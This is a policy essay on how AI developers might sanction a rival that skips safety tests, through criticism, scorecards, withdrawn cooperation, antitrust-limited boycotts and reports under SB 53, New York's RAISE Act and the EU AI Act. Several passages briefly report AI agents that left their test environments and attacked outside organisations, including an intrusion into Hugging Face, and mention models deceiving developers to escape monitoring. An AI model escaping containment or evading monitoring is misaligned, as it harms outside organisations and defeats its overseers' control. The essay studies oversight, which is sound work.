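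Audiences are right to discount such critics. Suppose, as before, that developers skip the tests in one release out of ten. A disinterested critic objects to 80% of those releases and, by mistake, to 5% of the others. When this critic objects, the chance that the developer skipped its tests is 64%, enough to justify public criticism. A rival that hopes to win customers also objects to 80% of the untested releases, but to 40% of the others. Its objection raises the chance from 10% to only 18%. Audiences discount honest rivals too, because they can't tell them apart from opportunists.

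Evidence that people can check without trusting the critic changes these figures. If a developer knows that outsiders will quickly expose a false charge, it has much less reason to make one. When its false charges fall to 5%, its charges are as credible as the disinterested critic's. Disclosing the interest, as Barak did, is decent but doesn't change the figures.

### Independent scorecards

Another remedy is to have someone other than a competitor compare developers. The Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. In the latest edition, from July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They used absolute standards, so every company could in principle have done well, but none did.

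| Developer | Grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

A scorecard of this kind meets many of the standards of fair criticism. The institute names its indicators, publishes the evidence, invites companies to respond and applies the same tests to all of them. Repeating the assessment also lets it record improvement, such as Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth.

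The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but openness also raises the score directly, and taking part in the survey is one of the indicators. The institute admits that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies tell it, and can't always distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. A company could therefore improve its grade somewhat by writing better documents.

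There are also doubts about the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the MisAnthropic Statement. Anthropic's first place suggests that the panel doesn't simply follow his opinions, but a company that gets a bad grade next time will find it easier to dismiss the Index as campaigning.

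Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises developers that release *open weights*, which anyone can download and modify. The objection is fair for one indicator, which covers whether users can remove a model's safeguards by further training. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework and answer a survey. Z.ai, which also releases open weights, scored higher than Mistral.

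The evidence that scorecards change behaviour is weak. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had answered it, up from almost none at first. He is not a neutral source, and xAI has since stopped answering. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. Some of them made the pledge depend on what competitors do. A bad grade is unlikely to reverse such a decision if the company believes it would lose the race by pausing alone.

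If graders tested the models directly, companies would find it harder to raise their grades through written policies alone. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The models differed widely, and open-weight models did worst. Such results still depend on the choice of tests, and they can't show whether a company would delay a dangerous release. Judging that requires looking at the company's rules and record. A developer that wants to criticise a rival would do well to cite a published indicator that also grades the developer itself.

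## Withdrawing cooperation from a rival

If public criticism doesn't change a rival's behavior, a developer can withdraw cooperation it was never obliged to give. Developers sell to one another, study models together and warn each other about attackers, so most of them have something to withhold.

### What a developer can withhold

| What the developer withholds | What the rival loses | What the developer loses | What third parties lose |
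|---|---|---|---|
| Access to its models | A tool for its staff and a yardstick for its own models | Revenue | Service, if the rival's products run on those models |
| Joint research | Results and skilled partners | The same | Any safety methods the project would have produced |
| Security information | Early notice of attacks and flaws | The rival's notices in return | Protection from attackers who come in through the rival |
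| Trade, such as computing capacity | Speed | Revenue and a name as a reliable supplier | Service, if the rival can't keep its products running |
| Membership of an industry body | A vote on shared standards | A regular chance to question the rival | Safety, if the rival drops the body's standards |

Refusing to deal with a rival does little harm to it if it can get the same thing elsewhere, and a developer can't withhold a model whose weights are already free to download. Suppose access to the best model is worth 4 units a year to the tenth developer, and access to the second-best is worth 3.5. If only the maker of the best model refuses to deal, the tenth developer loses half a unit a year. With an even chance of escaping the sanction and a discount factor of 0.9, its expected loss from a permanent refusal is about 2 units, against the 10 it gains by skipping its tests. If every maker of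 a comparable model refuses, the expected loss is 18. A developer that wants its refusal to have an effect therefore has a strong reason to recruit others, which raises antitrust questions.

Joint research is harder to replace, so ending it puts more pressure on the rival, but the partner that withdraws also loses the results. Withholding computing capacity can protect people directly. If the rival is about to train a dangerous model, a shortage of chips delays the training even if the rival learns nothing from it. A supplier could refuse capacity for new training while still providing what the rival's existing customers depend on.

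Expulsion from an industry body is the least promising of the five because it removes the rival from the meetings where others could press it to explain itself. Suspending the rival's vote would be a better sanction.

### Exchanges the code should protect

Suppose a developer discovers a flaw in the tenth developer's systems. If nobody fixes it, there is a one-in-five chance that attackers will use it, and an attack would harm the tenth developer by 5 units and its users by 100. Keeping quiet therefore creates an expected loss of 1 unit for the tenth developer and 20 for its users. Stopping the tenth developer from skipping its tests would save 30 units, so silence does more good than harm only if it makes that outcome more than 70 percentage points more likely. The prospect of losing 1 unit won't have that large an effect on a firm that gains 10 by skipping its tests.

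The joint project in the two-stage example was worth 12 units to the tenth developer and 5 to its partner, so when it ends, the partner loses about 0.4 units for each unit the tenth loses. But when the discoverer keeps quiet about the flaw, other people lose 20 units for each unit the tenth loses. The code should therefore let developers withhold things from a rival when the loss falls mainly on that rival, but protect exchanges when ending them would mainly hurt outsiders.

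Developers in the middle of a dispute are bad at estimating such ratios, so a short fixed list would work better than a formula. Whatever the rival has done, developers should keep up

- warnings about attacks and about flaws in the rival's systems;
- reports of dangerous behaviour that the rival's models may share;
- access to their own models for safety testing;
- help in an emergency.

A rival could exploit this list by spending less on security because it knows that others will warn it, or by describing a commercial request as safety testing. The code can limit both. A warning has to include enough detail for the rival to fix the flaw, but it needn't include a working attack, and the developer can bill the rival for the work afterwards. If the developer suspects that the rival wants access for something other than safety testing, an outside evaluator can run the tests.

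Joint research on safety methods is a difficult case because ending it may make the rival's next model more dangerous. A developer with several shared projects should first end the ones that make models more capable.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of an exchange worth protecting. According to CEI, a free-market think tank, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, it gave companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft a preview for defensive security work. Google competes with Anthropic in AI. If Anthropic withdrew Google's preview because of a quarrel over safety tests, people who use Google's software would be less secure. CEI also cites antitrust experts who think this coalition of companies may be illegal, so the law could discourage exchanges that a good code would protect.

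### Anthropic ends OpenAI's access to Claude

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company announced the move on 1 August, after discovering that OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, while preparing GPT-5. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a WIRED report that Anthropic's terms bar customers from using the service to build a competing product. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and Anthropic's decision "disappointing".

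Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had breached a commercial term, not that it had endangered anyone. This was a supplier enforcing a contract, so it isn't a precedent for punishing unsafe conduct.

Some of OpenAI's use of Claude did concern safety, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A good code would require this exception, but Anthropic did not explain how the cut-off would affect such work in practice. The two companies published their tests of each other's models later that August, but they had agreed on those tests before the cut-off, so the publication doesn't prove that access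 continued.

Anthropic's exception depends on why OpenAI wants access, but an engineer who measures how Claude handles a question about self-harm can use the same comparison to study safety and to learn how to beat Claude. Giving OpenAI a separate account for an agreed set of tests would be easier to enforce than a promise about its motives.

The case also suggests that one company's refusal to cooperate can have little effect. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, within days of losing access. We can't tell from this what a longer exclusion would have done, but if Anthropic had been trying to stop an unsafe release, it would have failed.

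### Copied model outputs

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly already blocked accounts they suspected of distillation. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms in China and other countries where it doesn't sell, and gave distillation as one of its reasons. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It promised better detection and stricter checks on accounts,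 and said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

Anthropic said these firms had broken commercial rules and an ordinary norm against fraud. It also argued that a copied model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. This is plausible, but it shows only that copying can lead to an unsafe release. A laboratory that distilled Claude, tested the result and added its own safeguards would have broken Anthropic's terms but not the testing norm. If another laboratory built a dangerous model without copying and released it untested, it would have broken only the testing norm. Developers that want to sanction a rival for endangering the public should therefore cite what the rival released, not where it got its training data.

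Blocking a fraudulent account doesn't have to be justified as a sanction, because nobody is entitled to service under a false name. The ownership rule is harder to defend as a response to copying. It excludes many companies that have copied nothing, so as a sanction it would fail the requirement in the law of countermeasures that only the responsible party should suffer. Anthropic justified the rule mainly on national security grounds, and it would have to be judged on those grounds.

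The accusations also come from the companies that hold the evidence and profit if customers believe them. Few outsiders can check who was behind 24,000 accounts. This lack of outside checking matters little while each developer only closes accounts on its own service, but it would matter a great deal if several developers agreed to exclude the accused firms.

### One refusal and a joint boycott

American law usually lets a single company choose its customers. The Supreme Court affirmed this in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), with an exception for companies trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Agreements between companies fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute. Courts judge most of them by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, as a Lawfare article on pauses in AI development explains. But they condemn a few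 kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. A court may therefore condemn a joint pause without weighing its benefits.

A joint refusal to deal can be illegal even when it punishes real misconduct. In the 1930s, American makers of women's clothes were losing sales to cheap copies of their designs, which neither copyright nor patents protected. They formed the Fashion Originators' Guild and refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals, with a right of appeal, to decide whether a dress was a copy, and circulated the names of shops that would not cooperate. It audited its own members and fined those who sold to a blacklisted shop. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies.

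In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled that the Guild's members could not combine to stop copying by boycott, even if copying had been unlawful in every state. The justices objected that the Guild acted as a private government, with its own rules, courts and punishments.

The Guild was a well-designed scheme of peer sanctions. It investigated before it punished, let the accused appeal, and fined members who broke the boycott, which solved second-order free riding. But it served its members' commercial interests, and much of the loss fell on shopkeepers and on customers who wanted cheap dresses. A rule consequentialist can agree with the verdict for those reasons. Developers that jointly refused to serve any laboratory accused of distillation would be repeating the Guild's scheme almost exactly, except that they would be trying to stop the copying of models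 rather than dresses.

Later decisions softened the rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court reserved automatic condemnation mainly for boycotts by firms that have market power or control something their competitors need. A small trade association therefore has some room to exclude a rival, but nine of the ten companies that make advanced AI would have little room to exclude the tenth.

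A paid body that decided when nine developers must stop dealing with the tenth would also look much like the Guild. Developers could reduce the legal risk by having the body only establish what happened. If it found that the tenth developer had skipped its tests, it would publish that finding, and each of the nine would decide for itself what to do. This would weaken the threat, because each could wait for the others to act first. Each developer could strengthen it a little by announcing beforehand how it will respond to such a finding, but a recent lawsuit suggests that even public announcements carry some legal risk.

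### The lawsuit over slowing AI down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he thinks a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The last step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei concedes that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support.

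Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei wanted the American government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but thought the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because the first step of Amodei's plan requires no agreement between competitors, and Altman committed OpenAI to it.

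Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in *Buist v. Anthropic* (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They claim that the companies formed an illegal agreement in public. According to the complaint, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of the essay, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then endorsed it too. The complaint also alleges that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement harms subscribers, who will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

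Asking permission has its own risks, because a company that says it needs a waiver can hardly claim later that it saw no legal problem. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint cites both Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's refusal to wait for one. Yet Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies making an agreement without an exemption, not to their asking the government for one or for rules.

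As of 3 October, no court had ruled on the claims or certified a class of subscribers, and the companies had not answered the complaint. Their answers were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product on sale, which may make damages hard to prove. Three executives who praise a competitor's essay have not obviously agreed to anything with its author or each other. The working group could be more important evidence if its members discussed how fast to develop models than if they discussed only how to test them. The complaint doesn't rest on a boycott, but if the court finds a shared limit on development speed illegal, a joint sanction against a developer that exceeds it will be even harder to defend.

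### Who wants an exemption

Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to defence legislation, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, as the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates. That article describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one.

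Commentators were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning it. A leader has an interest in a speed limit that binds its rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

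The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the fullest set of expert opinions in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). In November it asked a panel of antitrust specialists how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slower or coordinated releases. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One panelist recalled a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, makers of steel electrical conduit, who said plastic conduit was a fire hazard, packed a meeting to keep it out of a safety code.

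Several panel members recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge the company's proposed plan. Another member warned against letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected public safety as a defence. Only one of the quoted answers was open to an exemption. The Chamber chose the panel and doesn't give exact numbers, so the answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

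The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the FTC are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

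### Should the ideal code defer to antitrust law?

A rule consequentialist has good reasons to want developers to obey this law, though she has no special reverence for existing law. Suppose the code permitted a joint boycott whenever the participants gave a safety reason. Suppose also that a genuine boycott prevents a breach and does 20 units of net good, while a sham boycott does 60 units of harm to customers and the excluded firm. The permission then does more good than harm only if more than three in four boycotts are genuine. I would not expect so many to be genuine, since the firms that decide on a boycott may also gain the excluded firm's customers, and the code should not rely on their being so.

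A developer that defers to the law also gives up less than it seems to, because it may still criticise a rival, independently refuse to deal with it, or wait for the agencies to approve a joint plan. A company that learns to ignore one law when it believes the stakes are high enough will find it easier to ignore others, including AI safety laws.

The case for allowing joint refusals is that a single refusal does too little. On the figures above, one developer's refusal to supply its model takes about 2 units from a violator that gains 10, while a joint refusal takes 18. A law against joint refusals therefore forbids the kind that outweighs the violator's gain. Fear of the law may also stop cooperation that the law would allow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint testing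 and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial.

The size of the danger matters most. If a genuine boycott did 600 units of good by preventing a catastrophe, permitting boycotts would be worthwhile even if only one in ten were genuine. But as with the standard of proof, a looser rule for catastrophes would reward firms that exaggerate the danger, so the code should again leave real emergencies to Hooker's exception for preventing disasters.

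A better law would remove some of the conflict. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbours for safety collaboration, perhaps modelled on the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Such a law could protect warnings, incident reports and joint testing, the exchanges that most need it, without permitting boycotts. Developers may campaign for this law, but they shouldn't act as if it had passed.

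So the ideal code would normally require developers to obey antitrust law, even when a joint boycott would probably do some good. The exception for disasters would apply if a rival was about to release a model that threatened mass casualties, only a joint refusal to supply it with computing capacity could prevent the release, and no public authority could act in time. Developers that relied on the exception should tell the authorities at once what they were doing and why, and end the refusal as soon as the authorities could take over.

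## Reporting a rival and supporting public enforcement

Developers that refuse to supply a rival in an emergency should resume supply once a public authority can take over. The ideal code would also leave the heaviest sanctions for ordinary breaches to a public authority. That requires an authority with rules to enforce, but in September 2026 the American government chose to let AI developers police themselves.

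### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the government's new official name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control over its *frontier models*, the most capable kind:

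1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and the auditors.

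The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

These are primary rules and some rules about how a company should repair its own failures. The accord has no response rule for a signatory that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and no public authority receives reports under it or can impose sanctions (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies may decide for themselves how far their oversight goes.

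If all six companies were certain to comply, a rule for responding to violations would add nothing, and the accord would be close to the best code for them. But the accord makes peer sanctions difficult because each company's auditors report to its own board, so if one signatory never hired an auditor or ignored the auditor's findings, the other five might not find out.

A few additions to the accord would help even without fines. Each signatory could publish its auditor's name and main findings and promise to answer the other signatories' questions. It could also authorise the auditor to tell a named public agency about any fault the company doesn't fix. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei himself called the accord only "a start".

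### Why severe sanctions belong to a public body

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that without a government everyone may punish wrongdoers, but that people judge their own cases badly. He thought they lack a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out a sentence. The accord supplies part of a settled law, but no impartial judge and no power to carry out a sentence.

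A public body can get better evidence than rivals can. In the earlier example, a missing test report and an unanswered query left rivals only 80% sure of guilt, which isn't enough for a boycott. An investigator with legal powers can demand the test logs and question engineers under oath. Suppose the investigator finds against 95% of the example's 72 guilty developers and 2% of its 18 innocent ones. About 68 guilty developers and, on average, fewer than one innocent developer would be found guilty, so a guilty finding is more than 99% likely to be right.

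Public enforcement also gives the accused a fairer hearing than a rival does, since a rival can stop sharing research without having to persuade anyone. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. In California, the attorney general has to persuade a court.

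It is also harder for a developer to retaliate against a government than against a rival. A developer can answer a rival's boycott with its own, for example by ending a research partnership, but it has no such partnership with the state of California. It can still threaten to leave the state or spend money against politicians who support enforcement.

Finally, public enforcement imposes a smaller burden, and everyone shares it. Ending the joint project in the two-stage example lost 17 units in total. A fine of 20 units takes 20 from the developer and gives 20 to the public, so the only net loss is the expense of the proceedings. If the finding later proves wrong, the state can repay the fine.

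These advantages disappear if the public body does nothing. Regulators can be slow, understaffed or too friendly with the firms they oversee. The code should therefore let developers keep criticizing a rival, and individually refuse to deal with it where the law allows, while a case is pending. It shouldn't let them impose the heavier sanctions whenever they think the regulator is too slow, because any firm that wanted to hurt a competitor could make that complaint. Real emergencies still fall under Hooker's exception for preventing disasters.

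Developers still have to report breaches, give evidence, accept inspection themselves and support the law. Even reporting is open to second-order free riding. Suppose a report takes staff time worth 0.5 units and a rival's breach harms each developer by 2 units. Reporting is then worthwhile for a developer only if it raises the chance of preventing a breach by at least 25 percentage points. Preventing a breach saves 30 units in total, so the report is worthwhile overall if it raises that chance by at least about 2 points. The code has to require reports between these two thresholds, because they are worthwhile overall but not for the developer that writes them.

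### Three laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
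| Deadline for a developer to report its own incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Whistleblowers | Protects some safety staff | No separate section | Covered by the EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office for oversight | European Commission, through its AI Office |
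| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *large frontier developer* as one that has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

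SB 53 doesn't require any particular tests. A company that promises thorough testing in its framework violates the law if it skips the tests, but a company that promised little testing can do little without violating it. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report on each new model, but only large ones can be fined under the law. If the tenth developer had sales of $400 million, it could ignore its duties under SB 53 without risking a fine under that law.

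Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that developers have much of the expertise and detailed rules might soon be out of date, so under this design the state lets companies choose their own precautions and then checks what they say. The main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. This is a sensible first step, but the state needs enough staff and access to do the checking.

New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It covers developers that make frontier models available in New York, but exempts companies that only use or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72-hour deadline and the fines in the table come from FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act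 Is Now Law*, which describes the act before its final amendment. The final version lets a new state office write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a developer that took reasonable care to prevent an accident shouldn't be fined for it.

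### Whether a rival can use these channels

California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to let any "member of the public" report a *critical safety incident*, so a rival's staff can do so. The definition is narrow, however. It covers

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
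- a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A skipped test is none of these, and neither was OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, the most serious AI incident of the summer. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards its failure to cover the intrusion as a mistake. The office must review developers' reports about their own incidents, but it can choose whether to read reports from the public.

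A developer that believes a rival has skipped its tests should therefore write to the attorney general, who alone can sue for the law's fines. Outsiders can also complain in public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project did so again in September over risk assessments that OpenAI had allegedly failed to publish.

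Whistleblower protection covers the accused company's own staff. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees. If a worried engineer contacts a rival developer, the rival should refer the engineer to the attorney general and not ask for documents, because SB 53 doesn't protect someone who tells a competitor and the engineer might face a lawsuit over trade secrets.

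These channels matter because insiders often know about a danger long before rivals do. Duball, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face intrusion and that the company ignored them. Under SB 53, a safety employee could have gone to the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking its own framework. A warning based only on the danger of a badly secured test environment might not have qualified, because the law requires that danger to be catastrophic.

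The EU gives *downstream providers*, companies that build a model into their own systems, a formal right to complain. A rival that sells a product based on the accused developer's model should qualify. Other rivals can still send the AI Office information.

American antitrust law restricts joint reports less than joint boycotts. Under the Supreme Court's Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may together ask the government to act, even if they hope the action will hurt another company. The doctrine doesn't protect shams, such as a string of baseless complaints meant to burden a rival with proceedings. So nine developers could report the tenth together, even though they probably couldn't lawfully boycott it. Reporting together would also divide the work and make it harder for the tenth to retaliate against any one of them.

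### What a report should contain

California requires four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A complaint under the AI Act must describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the complainant thinks the developer broke them. Investigators would find a rival's report more useful if it also

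- quoted the promise or legal duty at issue, including the relevant clause of the accused developer's own framework;
- separated what the reporter's staff saw from what they inferred;
- attached original records, such as logs with their dates;
- included the rival's answer to any query and the innocent explanations that remain possible;
- disclosed what the reporter would gain from a finding against the rival, and its own record under the same rule.

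A confidential report can have a lower standard of proof than public criticism because someone will investigate before anyone is penalized. Suppose a report does 10 units of good if the rival is guilty, and having to answer the investigators does 2 units of harm to an innocent rival. Reporting then does more good than harm if the chance of guilt is above one in six. In the earlier example, a missing test report meant a one-in-three chance of guilt, which is high enough to justify reporting. After the rival answered a query, the chance fell to one in ten, which is too low. The reporter should therefore usually send a query first, unless the danger is urgent or the rival might destroy evidence.

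California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. The exemption protects the reporting developer from retaliation and the accused rival from rumours, but announcing the complaint to the press removes both protections. If the developer also wants to criticise the rival publicly, it should wait until it can meet the 50% standard.

Inspecting every company that reports a rival, under the same rule, could discourage false reports, but it would also lead companies with faults of their own to keep quiet, just as they would if hypocrites had no right to criticise. Routine inspection of every developer avoids this problem because a company can't escape inspection by staying silent. A developer that knowingly makes a false report should pay the expenses of the company it accused.

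### What the fines deter

For a developer with $60 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum of 3% is $1.8 billion. If the chance of being fined is one in four, the expected loss is $450 million, so even the maximum deters only gains up to that amount. The same calculation for the state laws gives much smaller figures:

| | Maximum fine | Time to earn it in sales | Largest gain deterred at a one-in-four chance |
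|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.8 billion | 11 days | $450 million |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 26 minutes | $750,000 |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 9 minutes | $250,000 |
| California | $1 million | 9 minutes | $250,000 |

Suppose skipping the tests lets this developer release a model a month early, and the extra month is worth 1% of its annual sales, or $600 million. The EU's maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying was at least one in three. Even if California caught every breach, it would have to prove 600 separate violations for its fines to match the gain.

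The state fines may still be enough to enforce duties that require little sacrifice from developers. A company that has already run its tests gains little by withholding the results, so a $1 million fine and some bad publicity could persuade it to publish them. Such fines suit a law meant mainly to collect information, but they won't persuade a company to delay a profitable model.

More frequent inspections may work better than a higher maximum fine. If routine inspections raised the chance of a fine from one in four to three in four, the EU's existing maximum would deter violations worth up to $1.35 billion. Wrongful fines would probably become rarer too, because inspectors would see more of the evidence.

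Orders can also deter more than fines do. If a quarter of the developer's sales are in the EU, losing access to that market for three months would cut its sales by $3.75 billion, about twice the maximum fine. But such an order would also hurt customers who depend on the model, so the Commission should reserve it for models that are dangerous to use.

Older laws fill some of the gaps. The California Department of Justice began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August, and the state later sued over it as a public nuisance. Duball also describes a class action under California's computer fraud law. Such cases can add to a developer's expected loss, but they give developers less guidance in advance because developers can't easily predict how an old law will apply to an autonomous agent.

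### The Commission's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's powers may soon have their first major test. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that had left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. In December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

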